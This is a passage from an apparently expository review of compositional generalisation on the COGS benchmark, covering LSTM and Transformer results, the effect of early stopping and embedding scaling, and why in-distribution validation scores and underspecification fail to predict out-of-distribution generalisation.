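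Counting these near misses along with the exact matches changes which model did best. The one-directional LSTM was right to within one word on 75% of the generalisation set, the bidirectional LSTM on 72% and the Transformer on only 52%. The near misses are still errors, since a formula about a director does not state the meaning of a sentence about a shark, but the LSTMs had usually found the right template and filled one of its blanks with the wrong word.

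The Transformer's wrong outputs were on average 42 token edits away from the correct answer, compared with 14 for the one-directional LSTM and 11 for the bidirectional one. About 12% of the Transformer's errors lacked the final closing parenthesis that every well-formed output for a sentence must have, compared with only 0.5% of the LSTMs' errors. For "Emma appreciated the hedgehog", one Transformer produced just a single asterisk.

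The same contrast appears in the active-to-passive case, where the Transformer did so well. Over five runs it made 49 errors in 5,000 attempts, but 39 of them had the wrong structure. For "The tool was blessed by the girl", it produced the meaningless term `tool(x_3, x_1)`, which treats "tool" as a relation between two things. The one-directional LSTM made 2,591 errors on the same sentences, but only seven had the wrong structure. A typical LSTM error was writing `inflate.theme` instead of `bless.theme` for "A balloon was blessed".

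Kim suggests that the models are more likely to produce outputs that were common in training than outputs that match the input. In training, `Audrey` often appeared as the theme after "Emma drew" and `Lina` never did, so a model writes `Audrey` instead of `Lina`, even though Audrey isn't in the sentence.

To test a remedy, Kim first trained the models to translate news text word by word, a task in which every input word has exactly one counterpart in the output. This raised the Transformer's generalisation accuracy from 37% to 62% and cut its one-word errors from 25.1% to 5.7% of examples, which supports the diagnosis for the Transformer. The LSTMs made more of these errors but did not benefit noticeably. Kim found that they had also learned the word-by-word task less well. No model made real progress on the structural cases.

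### A larger model and more examples

Kim and Linzen also varied the size of the Transformer. A version with 45 million weights averaged 20% on the generalisation set, compared with 35% for the main model and 37% for a version with 5.3 million weights. Validation accuracy was 95% or 96% at all three sizes.

Making the model almost five times larger did not reliably help, but the experiment does not show that larger models generalise worse. The five runs of the 45-million-weight model had a standard deviation of 26 points, more than their average, so at least one run must have scored above 45% while the other four averaged under 15%. The difference of 15 points from the main model is little more than one standard error. The experiment also showed that two runs with nearly the same validation score could generalise very differently.

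Later results from Kim suggest that even the original averages were fragile. Kim retrained all three models with ten seeds each, using a larger vocabulary and a version of COGS in which placeholder tokens replaced the exposure words. The added vocabulary never appears in COGS, but it affects the random initial weights and one training setting. The one-directional LSTM's average generalisation accuracy fell from 32% to 21%. The Transformer's average was 37%, close to the original 35%, but its standard deviation rose from 6 to 19 points. Average validation accuracy stayed between 96% and 99%.

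Raising the number of exposure examples from one to 100 per word had a much clearer effect.

| Model | Generalisation, 1 exposure | Generalisation, 100 exposures | Validation, 1 exposure | Validation, 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 35% | 63% | 96% | 94% |
| One-directional LSTM | 32% | 54% | 99% | 100% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 16% | 50% | 99% | 99% |

All three models improved greatly with more exposures, so having too few was part of the reason they had struggled with the lexical cases. But the Transformer's validation accuracy fell by two points. Anyone choosing between the two Transformers by validation accuracy would have kept the one that generalised far worse. Validation accuracy could not reflect the improvement because the validation set contains none of the exposure words.

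Even with the extra examples, the Transformer averaged only 73% on the lexical cases, although a person would hardly need 100 sentences containing a word to understand it in another. Accuracy on the structural cases, which use no exposure examples, stayed at or near zero.

The results for isolated words are the most surprising. "Shark" on its own has only one correct output, so its 100 exposure examples must be identical. They raised the Transformer's accuracy from 17% to 83% with "shark" as a subject, and from 6% to 82% with "shark" as an object. The LSTMs did not improve, and stayed at 5% or below in both cases. Repetition alone was enough for the Transformer to use the word in sentences. The LSTMs apparently needed examples of a word in context, since they improved greatly on words that appeared in 100 different sentences.

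The larger training set seems to repeat the other vocabulary entries too, so the gains may not come entirely from the exposure examples. Published scores may also come from different training sets, so comparing them requires checking which one each paper used. For instance, Wu and colleagues list Kim and Linzen's result as 63% in a table of COGS scores. That matches the Transformer with 100 exposures, not the 35% from the main experiment.

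### Architecture or training?

Kim and Linzen concluded that the models they had tested could not score highly on COGS, and that doing so would probably require an architecture with a stronger structural bias, meaning a stronger built-in tendency to learn rules about phrases. For the structural cases, they suggested tree-structured networks, which combine words into phrases and phrases into sentences, because earlier work had found that such networks generalise better to longer inputs. For the lexical cases, they pointed to a recurrent network by Gordon and colleagues that is designed to treat words of the same kind as interchangeable and had already solved the SCAN splits that hold out a single word.

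The experiments supported this only in part. Kim and Linzen varied the architecture, the size of the Transformer and the number of exposure examples, but they trained every model with much the same procedure, so a poor score could have been due to either the architecture or the training. Kim acknowledged in the dissertation that the experiments tested only a few of the many possible Transformer and LSTM configurations. In a talk on the same research, *Compositional Linguistic Generalization in Artificial Neural Networks*, Kim (2022) added that the result was "not a general claim about the architecture".

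The caution was justified, because when Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's code, the Transformer's generalisation accuracy rose from 35% to 65%. That closed about half of the gap between its validation and generalisation scores without a new architecture or more data. Further changes to the training setup brought a Transformer to 81%. But in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, that model still scores zero on all three structural cases, so Kim and Linzen's argument for a different architecture remained unresolved for new structures.

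## What early stopping did to the scores

Kim and Linzen stopped a training run when the validation loss had not improved for 2,500 steps. Each step updates the weights once, using a batch of 128 examples, so 2,500 steps are about 13 passes through the training set. This rule ended the Transformer's training much too early.

### Training past the stopping point

Csordás and colleagues doubted early stopping because any reasonable model gets nearly every validation example right, and it may not generalise best at the point where its validation loss stops falling. Disabling early stopping in the original code, with no other change, raised the Transformer's generalisation accuracy from 35% to 65%. In their own code, they trained Transformers for a fixed 50,000 steps, about 265 passes through the training data, and changed some other settings. The best of these models reached 80% or 81%.

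They also measured generalisation accuracy every 500 steps and marked where the original early-stopping rule would have ended each run. In some configurations, the model had reached less than half of its final generalisation accuracy by that point.

The Transformers that were stopped early had also not quite finished learning the training distribution. They averaged 96% on the validation set, while the long runs reached 100%. In this one comparison, the models that generalised better also had higher validation accuracy, but the difference was only four points, compared with about 45 points in generalisation accuracy.

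Early stopping also made the scores depend heavily on chance. When Csordás and colleagues changed the random seed in the official code from 1 to 2, the Transformer's generalisation accuracy was 2.5%. That is more than five standard deviations below the average that Kim and Linzen reported, so their five runs had probably understated the spread. The type of graphics processor also affected the score. This is probably because early stopping halts runs at different points while accuracy is still rising, so small differences in timing produce large differences in score. After 50,000 steps, the standard deviation across five runs of the best standard Transformer rounds to zero. No spread is available for the 65% figure, so it is best read as approximate.

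Wu and colleagues later repeated the long training with a Transformer less than half the size. They trained it for 300 passes with each of 20 seeds, and it scored 81.3% on average (95% confidence interval 80.7% to 81.9%). The high score therefore does not depend on one lucky seed or one piece of software.

An LSTM also trained for 200 passes averaged 32.1%, almost the same as Kim and Linzen's one-directional LSTM with early stopping. The gap between the Transformer and the LSTM grew from three points with early stopping to 49 with long training. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the LSTM, because its batches were four times larger and it received only about 9,400 updates, compared with about 57,000 for the Transformer. Still, early stopping seems to have hidden a real difference between the architectures.

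Early stopping also made later methods look better than they were. For a while, 35% was the score that new methods had to beat on COGS. In a table of published results compiled by Wu and colleagues, a meta-learning method by Conklin and colleagues scores 75% and a set of modified Transformers by Ontañón and colleagues scores 48%. But an ordinary Transformer reached 65% through longer training alone, beating the modified Transformers, and 81% through longer training combined with other settings, beating both methods.

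### Embedding scaling and other settings

The long runs also differed from the original ones in learning rate and label smoothing. Csordás and colleagues kept the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, at 0.0001 throughout, whereas the original schedule raised it for 4,000 steps and then gradually lowered it. They dropped label smoothing, which trains a model to keep a little probability on wrong tokens so that it does not become overconfident.

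They studied the embedding scaling setting most closely. A Transformer represents each token by a word embedding, which is a learned list of numbers. Attention alone does not account for word order, so the model adds a second list to the first, the position embedding, which depends only on where the token stands. In these models the position embedding follows a fixed pattern of sines and cosines between −1 and 1. If the numbers in the word embedding are much smaller than that, the sum mostly reflects the token's position and only faintly reflects the word.

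The three schemes they compared handle this differently. In the table, *E* is the word embedding, *P* is the position embedding and *d* is the length of each embedding. Here *d* is 512, so √*d* is about 22.6.

| Scheme | Input to the model | Typical size of *E* at the start | Validation accuracy | Generalisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding upscaling | √*d* · *E* + *P* | 0.04 | 100% | 78% (± 3) |
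| No scaling | *E* + *P* | 1 | 100% | 62% (± 6) |
| Position embedding downscaling | *E* + *P*/√*d* | 0.04 | 100% | 80% (± 0) |

Upscaling is the usual method, and the original COGS models used it. Csordás and colleagues proposed downscaling. The two schemes give identical validation scores, but their generalisation scores differ by up to 18 points.

The balance between word and position can't explain the gap between downscaling and no scaling, the two schemes that differ most. At the start of training, both have the same balance, and downscaling only makes every number 22.6 times smaller. The size of the stored word embeddings may matter more. It is about 0.04 in both of the good schemes and 1 in the poor one. The decoder uses the same embeddings to score candidates for the next token, so large values produce extreme scores from the start, and each update changes the embeddings proportionally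 less. This is only a conjecture, and it doesn't fit every dataset. On PCFG, a set of list-manipulation tasks, no scaling beat upscaling by 63% to 47%, although the upscaled runs were unstable.

A model with the original scaling scheme already reached 78%, so the new scheme contributed little to the overall rise. The rise from 65% to 78% came with the fixed learning rate, the removal of label smoothing and the move to different code.

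Changes to the architecture mattered even less. A Transformer whose attention uses the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions scored 81%, the best result. One that reuses the same weights in every layer scored 78%, and one with both changes scored 77%. All three had 100% validation accuracy.

Csordás and colleagues could see these differences only on the generalisation set, and where they had tried several scaling schemes, they reported the best one. Their 81% therefore shows what a Transformer can reach on COGS. Someone with only the validation set could just as easily have picked the scheme that scores 62%, so Csordás and colleagues called for a separate validation set for generalisation.

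### Why loss can mislead even on the right data

Even if researchers had such a set and stopped training when the loss on it stopped falling, they might still stop too early. Csordás and colleagues found that loss and accuracy on the COGS generalisation set rise together during training. On the ordinary validation set, loss falls as accuracy rises, as expected.

The loss here is cross-entropy, which is −ln *p* averaged over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Accuracy depends only on which token has the highest probability, while the loss also depends on how confident the model is.

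As a made-up example, take ten test sentences and suppose that each output turns on a single token.

| Sentences | *p* early in training | *p* late in training | Loss early, each | Loss late, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 that are right throughout | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 5 that go from wrong to right | 0.2 | 0.99 | 1.61 | 0.01 |
| 2 that stay wrong | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 1.61 | 9.21 |
| **Average loss** | | | **1.28** | **1.85** |
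| **Accuracy** | | | **30%** | **80%** |

Accuracy has risen from 30% to 80%, but the loss has also risen, by almost half. The eight sentences that end up right have lowered the total loss by 9.5, while the two wrong ones have raised it by 15.2. The loss on a sentence cannot fall below zero, so a correct answer can reduce the total only so far, but a confident mistake can increase it without limit. A researcher who chose the model with the lower loss would therefore keep the one that gets three sentences right instead of eight.

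Csordás and colleagues found this pattern when they measured the loss of each test example separately on one of the CFQ splits. They called an example good if the model got it exactly right at any point in training, and bad otherwise. The total loss fell on the good examples but rose by more on the bad ones. They did this analysis for CFQ, not COGS, but the three structural cases in COGS are an obvious source of bad examples. These cases make up a seventh of the generalisation set, and the models almost always get them wrong.

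On PCFG, the loss fell, rose and then fell again while accuracy climbed steadily. Early stopping based on loss, with limited patience, could easily end training while the loss was rising. Csordás and colleagues therefore recommend using accuracy, not loss, to decide when to stop and which settings to keep.

### What longer training repaired

The long-trained Transformer comes close to the 86% ceiling for models that fail every structural case. Wu and colleagues list it at 95% on the lexical cases and 0% on each structural case, for an overall score of 6/7 × 95% ≈ 81%. The early-stopped Transformer averaged only 41% on the lexical cases, and the 46-point improvement in overall score came entirely from those cases.

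In Wu and colleagues' own 20 runs, the Transformer did make slight progress on one structural case, averaging 8.4% on deeper PP nesting. It averaged 0.4% on deeper sentential complements and 0% on PP modifiers of subjects. Together, the three cases add less than half a point to the overall score.

Better lexical learning cannot raise a model's score much further. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) reports that a Transformer Lake and Baroni trained by meta-learning in 2023 scored above 99% on the lexical cases but 0% on the structural ones. Its overall score is therefore about 85%.

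Kim and Linzen had suggested that both lexical and structural generalisation would need new architectures. They were mostly wrong about the lexical cases, where a standard Transformer needed only more training and better settings. Longer training did not solve the structural cases, so they may still be right about those.

### Why the lexical gains may come late

One hypothesis is that the model learns slowly from the exposure examples because there are so few of them. They make up 15 of the 24,155 training examples, yet 18,000 of the 21,000 generalisation examples depend on them. Each appears once per pass, so the model would train on "hedgehog" 13 times in the 13 passes that the original rule allowed without progress, compared with about 265 times in 50,000 steps. Early in training, the thousands of ordinary sentences dominate the updates. Once the model gets those right, they change the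 weights much less, and the rare examples have relatively more influence. Validation accuracy doesn't measure what the model learns from the exposure examples, because the validation set lacks the exposure words.

The best evidence for the hypothesis is that repetition alone can help. The early-stopped Transformer scored 63% with 100 exposure examples per word, about the same as the 65% from longer training with one example per word, even though the extra examples of isolated words were just copies.

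The results for names, on which the early-stopped models did especially badly, support the same conclusion. The table compares Kim and Linzen's Transformers with the one Wu and colleagues trained for longer.

| Case | Early stopping, 1 exposure | Early stopping, 100 exposures | 300 passes, 1 exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject to object, name | 30% | 54% | 74% |
| Isolated word to subject, name | 0% | 24% | 98% |
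| Isolated word to object, name | 0% | 23% | 62% |
| PP modifier on object to PP modifier on subject | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A Transformer that has seen "Paula" only as a vocabulary entry can thus learn to use it as a subject almost perfectly if trained for long enough. The last row also fits the hypothesis, because no exposure example is relevant to that case. But the long-trained model also had a different learning rate and different position embeddings, so the extra passes may not explain all of the gain.

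Wu and colleagues observed large differences between runs on the isolated words and suggested that these depend on when in training the model sees the single example.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between the number of examples and training time on a different task. Its models answer questions that require combining two facts, such as who is the mother of a book's author. A model trained for a long time on few such questions and one trained briefly on many found the answer the same way, by first identifying the intermediate person or thing, such as the book's author.

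However, repeated exposure alone does not explain why a model learns to use "hedgehog" in other sentences, because the model can memorise the formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake" without learning that "hedgehog" behaves like any other noun. A more direct test of the hypothesis would track each lexical case through training while varying how often the exposure examples are repeated.

### Late generalisation on other tasks

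Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after a model has fitted its training data. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) distinguishes two forms. In classic grokking, a model that has memorised its training examples eventually does well on new ones from the same distribution. In structural grokking, the model already does well on those and later switches to a rule that also works outside the distribution. The distinction matters for early stopping because an ordinary validation set will eventually reveal classic grokking but not structural grokking.

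Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) coined the term "structural grokking" in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*. One of their tasks was to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that can swim will bark", the correct question begins with "will", the auxiliary of the main clause, but a model that has learned to move the first auxiliary will begin with "can". Both rules fit all the training examples. When early stopping on validation accuracy would have ended training, the models averaged under 40% on sentences where the two rules produce different questions. By the end of training, after 300,000 steps, they averaged almost 90%. Very shallow and very deep models seldom or never switched to the main-clause rule.

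Longer training can improve structural generalisation on some tasks, which makes its failure on the structural cases of COGS more striking. But COGS is more demanding, because it requires an entire formula without a mistake, while Murty and colleagues scored only the first word of each question.

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, looked for late gains on a task much closer to COGS. They trained Transformers for 500 passes through the training data, without early stopping, on sentences in which PP modifiers attach only to direct objects. They then tested modifiers on indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", and on subjects. When producing logical forms, the models scored 99.8% on ordinary test sentences, 55% on modified indirect objects and 0.1% on modified subjects. Accuracy rose quickly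 on ordinary sentences and slowly on modified indirect objects. Because this test involves a new structure rather than rare words, a shortage of exposure examples cannot be the only cause of late generalisation.

Kumon and Yanaka also trained the models to translate the sentences into Japanese. The score on modified indirect objects improved only slightly late in training. But when they searched for a part of the network that did better on its own, they found one that reached 91% and kept improving through all 500 passes. A model may therefore keep learning something useful without any sign of it in its outputs. However, they used examples of the new structure to find that part, so the model could not have reached 91% unaided.

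Experiments with images have been less encouraging. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained an image-recognition network for up to 240 times as many steps as usual (60,000 passes through one dataset instead of 250) and tested it on unseen combinations of familiar attributes, such as a car's type and orientation. The network memorised its training images, but longer training brought no late improvement on the unseen combinations, and in several cases accuracy collapsed even on new images from the training distribution. *COGITAO* (2025), which uses visual puzzles to test compositional generalisation, also reports no benefit from more training steps or more examples.

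## Why a validation set cannot see the difference

The validation set could not have shown Csordás and colleagues which of their Transformers generalised best, however many sentences it contained. A validation set drawn from the training distribution contains no examples of a kind that distribution never produces, so it cannot measure how well a model handles them.

### Equal error on one distribution, any error on another

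Let *P* be the process that generated the 30,000 ordinary COGS sentences, and let *Q* be the process of picking a sentence at random from the generalisation set. Each sentence *x* has one correct logical form *y*(*x*). A model *f* then has two error rates:

err_P(*f*) = the probability that *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*(*x*) when *x* comes from *P*

err_Q(*f*) = the probability that *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*(*x*) when *x* comes from *Q*

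Validation accuracy is an estimate of 1 − err_P(*f*), and the generalisation score is 1 − err_Q(*f*).

Suppose there is a set *S* of sentences such that *P* never produces a sentence in *S* and *Q* produces only sentences in *S*, so that *P*(*S*) = 0 and *Q*(*S*) = 1. Then for any model *f* and any error rate *e* that is possible under *Q*, there is a model *g* with err_P(*g*) = err_P(*f*) and err_Q(*g*) = *e*.

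To prove this, let *g* give the same output as *f* on every sentence outside *S*. Inside *S*, choose a subset *W* with *Q*(*W*) = *e*, and let *g* be wrong on *W* and right on the rest of *S*. The two models differ only on sentences that *P* never produces, so their error rates under *P* are equal. Every sentence drawn from *Q* is in *S*, and *g* is wrong on exactly those in *W*, so err_Q(*g*) = *Q*(*W*) = *e*.

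A larger validation set would not help, because *f* and *g* give the same output on every sentence it could contain. If only a fraction *q* of *Q* lies in *S*, the problem is smaller, but two models that give the same outputs on everything *P* can produce can still differ in their error under *Q* by as much as *q*.

Classical theory doesn't guarantee that high validation accuracy will carry over to a different distribution. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) explains that the known guarantees bound the difference between a model's accuracies on two distributions by some distance between the distributions. One such distance, total variation, equals 1 when the distributions have no examples in common, so the guarantee is then only that the accuracies differ by at most 100 points. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that a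 model with the lowest possible error on one distribution can be nearly perfect there and fail on another because of a misleading correlation in the training data.

The proof above allows *g* to be any function, including one that no network would learn. It therefore shows that a validation score alone guarantees nothing about *Q*. It does not show that trained networks with equal validation scores will differ.

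### Two rules for prepositional phrases

COGS has two plausible rules for where a PP modifier can attach. Rule A allows it to attach to any noun phrase, while rule B allows it to attach only to an object. Suppose two models know the rest of the grammar perfectly and differ only in this rule.

| Sentence | Where it can occur | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noah ate the cake on the plate. | Training, validation and test sets | Right | Right |
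| The cake on the table burned. | Generalisation set only | Right | Wrong |

Both models score 100% on the validation set, since all its modifiers are on objects. On the 1,000 sentences with modified subjects, the model with rule A scores 100%. The other model cannot analyse "the cake on the table" as a subject. If it chooses the noun nearest the verb, for instance, it writes `burn.theme(x_5, x_4)`, which means the table burned. It makes the same kind of mistake on all 1,000 sentences and scores 0%.

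Rule B also accurately describes the grammar that produced the training sentences, so no amount of data from that grammar would contradict it. The depth cases allow a similar pair of rules, one that permits any number of nested phrases and one that stops at two. Two models could therefore agree on every validation sentence and every lexical case and still differ by 3/21, or about 14 percentage points, in their overall generalisation score.

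### Missing support

The support of a distribution is the set of examples it can produce. Every sentence in the COGS generalisation set contains one of the 15 exposure words or one of the three new structures. Kim and Linzen kept both out of the 30,000 ordinary sentences, so COGS meets the condition of the proof, with *Q*(*S*) = 1.

Validation sentences are also new to the model, but in a weaker sense. The generator could have produced any of them for the training set, but it could never have produced a generalisation sentence such as "The baby liked the hedgehog" for that set.

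A few validation sentences with modified subjects would be enough to tell rules A and B apart. If they made up 1% of the validation set, a model with rule B would get those 30 sentences wrong and score 99%, while one with rule A would still score 100%. But an in-distribution validation set follows the same distribution as the training set, so about 240 of the 24,000 ordinary training sentences would also have modified subjects, and the structure would no longer be new. An in-distribution validation set therefore cannot test a combination that is absent from training.

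Even when a construction appears in the validation distribution, failing on it barely lowers validation accuracy if the construction is rare. If it makes up a share *r* of the distribution, a model that always gets it wrong loses at most *r* in accuracy. With *r* at 0.1%, that would be about three sentences in the COGS validation set.

### Saturation

A validation score is saturated when the models are so close to 100% that it cannot rank them. Suppose a model makes no errors on the 3,000 validation sentences. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%. A perfect score therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the model's error rate under *P* is at most about 0.1%.

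This result is a very good guide to how the model will do on more sentences of the same kind, but it can't be used to compare two models that both achieve it. For example, suppose one model has a true error rate of 0.02% and another 0.08%. The better model has a 55% chance of a perfect score and the worse one a 9% chance, but if both get perfect scores, the scores don't show which is better. It would take about 11,000 validation sentences for the difference between their error rates to be twice its standard error. Even then, the comparison would apply only to err_P.

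Csordás and colleagues found the same ceiling on nearly all of the five datasets they studied. The exception was PCFG, the set of list-manipulation tasks, where validation scores were slightly below the ceiling. There the embedding scheme that generalised worst also had the lowest validation accuracy, 92% against 96% and 97% for the other two. This is too little evidence for a trend, particularly as the runs with the worst scheme were unstable, but it shows that lower validation accuracy can signal poor generalisation when scores aren't saturated.

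Scores well below 100% can have a similar problem if the real differences between models are small. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs in which the smaller version of BERT, a Transformer already trained on a large body of text, was fine-tuned (trained further) on a paraphrase task. The best 15% of runs by validation score beat the average test score by only 0.09 percentage points, although the validation and test sets came from the same distribution.

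Test error in these runs had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of the true error rates was 0.21 points. Differences in true error rate therefore accounted for about 7% of the variance in test error, and most of the rest came from which examples happened to be in the test set. For the larger version of BERT, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, and validation scores predicted test scores better.

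### Underspecification

Missing support and saturation explain why a validation set cannot tell certain models apart, but not why training produces such different models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar error on the training distribution. If the procedure responds only to that error, which of these models it returns is arbitrary, and it may miss one that would also work on other distributions.

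They give an example from epidemiology. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for *D* days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, so we can estimate only this difference from early case counts. If it is 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 fit the data, and so do β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. But with the first pair, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, less than 5%. More data from the early weeks would not show which pair is right.

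The problem long predates machine learning. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) cites the philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1955 work for the point that data underspecify the generalisations that produced them. In Goodman's best-known example, "grue" describes things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The available data likewise support both Rule A and Rule B for prepositional phrases.

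D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a structural conflict, where the best model for the training distribution must rely on something that fails elsewhere. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks were informative in the training images, so a model that ignored them would have done worse there. COGS has no such conflict, because a model can follow rule A and generalise without losing validation accuracy.

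The network's inductive bias (its tendency to learn some rules more readily than others) and the random seed determine which of several equally good rules it learns. Conklin, Wang and colleagues (2021) saw the effect of both on COGS in preliminary experiments for *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize*. Almost all the sequence-to-sequence models scored above 99% on the validation set, but generalisation scores ranged from 10% to 70%.

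They then trained several models with ten seeds each. Some models used meta-learning, in which an update made on one batch of training examples must also help on a second batch of similar examples. The version in the table picks the second batch by comparing the tree structures of the logical forms.

| Model | In-distribution test accuracy | Generalisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.7% | 34.5% (± 4.5) |
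| LSTM with meta-learning | 99.7% | 41.0% (± 4.9) |
| Transformer | 99.5% | 58.6% (± 3.7) |
| Transformer with meta-learning | 99.6% | 66.7% (± 4.4) |

The plain LSTM did slightly better than the plain Transformer on ordinary sentences but 24 points worse on the generalisation set. The random seed mattered almost as much as the architecture. With another version of the meta-learning method, which compares sentences word by word, the best of ten Transformers scored 73% and the worst 54%, a gap more than twice the average gain from the best method. Conklin and colleagues noticed that some seeds did consistently better than others across different methods, so a fair comparison has to use the same seeds for every method.

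Some of this spread may come from short training. Conklin and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps, whereas the best standard Transformer of Csordás and colleagues trained for 50,000 and hardly varied between seeds. Even with longer training, the choice of embedding scheme changed the generalisation score by up to 18 points without affecting validation accuracy.

In the structural cases, however, both rules for prepositional phrases fit the training data, yet the early COGS models scored zero on modified subjects with every seed. The networks' inductive bias consistently favours something other than rule A. D'Amour and colleagues detect underspecification by comparing runs with different seeds, which would not reveal it here. They call their method a conservative indicator for a similar reason, since a few runs cannot explore all the models that fit the data.

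### The same pattern outside COGS

Other synthetic tasks give similar results. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) cites an experiment by Weber and colleagues with 50 runs of one sequence-to-sequence model on a symbol-replacement task. All the runs scored above 99% on the ordinary test set, but their scores on one of the harder sets ranged from near 0% to over 90%. Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 recurrent networks to combine lookup tables. Most failed to generalise compositionally, but a few did well.

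These tasks, like COGS, could be criticised for deliberately leaving out the examples that would have settled the matter, so McCoy and colleagues used ordinary English. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a dataset in which shallow strategies, such as checking whether two sentences share the same words, often give the wrong answer.

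All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI validation set. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on HANS questions like whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would give 50%, so even the best model was only 16 points above chance. The variation was concentrated in one of the six main HANS categories, while the other five were fairly stable.

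This result shows that underspecification can cause problems even when the data has no deliberate gap and validation accuracy is far from saturated. MNLI does contain some pairs of sentences that share most of their words without one following from the other, but they are apparently too rare to affect the validation score much.

According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the models that handled word order and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of possible weights where a model can change gradually without its loss rising much. The small random differences between runs thus seem to determine which basin a model ends up in, and models in the different basins do about equally well on MNLI.

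D'Amour and colleagues found the same kind of variation in image recognition. They trained a standard network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. Accuracy on ordinary images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. None of the correlations between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on corrupted ones was clearly different from zero.

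### When the two accuracies rise together

Validation scores often do predict performance under new conditions, and much of applied machine learning relies on this. Miller and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and found that accuracy on shifted data often follows accuracy on ordinary data very closely. They called the pattern "accuracy on the line" because the models lie near a straight line when one accuracy is plotted against the other on a suitable scale.

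The scale is the probit, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% is a larger step than going from 50% to 51%. The table gives *R*², which is 1 for a perfect linear fit.

| Training data | Shifted test data | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small labelled photographs | A new test set collected in much the same way | 0.997 |
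| ImageNet | A new test set collected in much the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from other cameras | 0.88 for pretrained models, 0.54 for others |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test images with random noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the model's settings, the amount of training data or the length of training moved models along the line. On COGS, by contrast, longer training nearly doubled the Transformer's generalisation score while validation accuracy rose by only a few points.

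Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical setting in which such a line appears. There are two classes, whose examples form round clouds centred on μ and −μ in *d* dimensions, with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). The shift changes the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread to γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives:

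Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The first term on the right is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the direction of the shift. If Δ is independent of the weights, this term is of order 1/√*d* and almost vanishes in high dimensions. With a slope of 0.7, for instance, a model with 95% accuracy on the original data would have about 87% on the shifted data, and a model with 99% would still be more accurate, at about 95%.

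COGS violates the assumption of independence by design. Kim and Linzen chose exactly the combinations that the training data leave out, rather than changing the sentences in a random direction. A model's behaviour on these combinations depends most on which rule it happened to learn.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) summarises another explanation, from Mania and Sra. Models' accuracies on the original and shifted data should fall along a line if individual examples are about as likely in one as in the other, and if a weaker model seldom gets an example right that a stronger model gets wrong. The first condition fails completely in COGS, where the examples in one distribution have zero probability in the other. The second is doubtful too, since Kim and Linzen's Transformer and LSTM were good at different cases.

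### Exceptions, and a dispute about benchmarks

Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions. The clearest is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test breast cancer detection. Its shifted images come from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on the new one. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

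On the same dataset, Teney and colleagues found that accuracy on the new hospital could fall as accuracy on the familiar ones rose. They retrained the last layer of existing networks with different seeds for one to ten passes. Within most groups of comparable models, more passes slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all the groups together, the trend disappeared, and the remaining models had similar accuracy on the familiar hospitals but widely varying accuracy on the new one. They argue that earlier studies missed such inverse correlations because they sampled too narrow a range of models. Four of five other datasets they examined showed inverse correlations to some extent.

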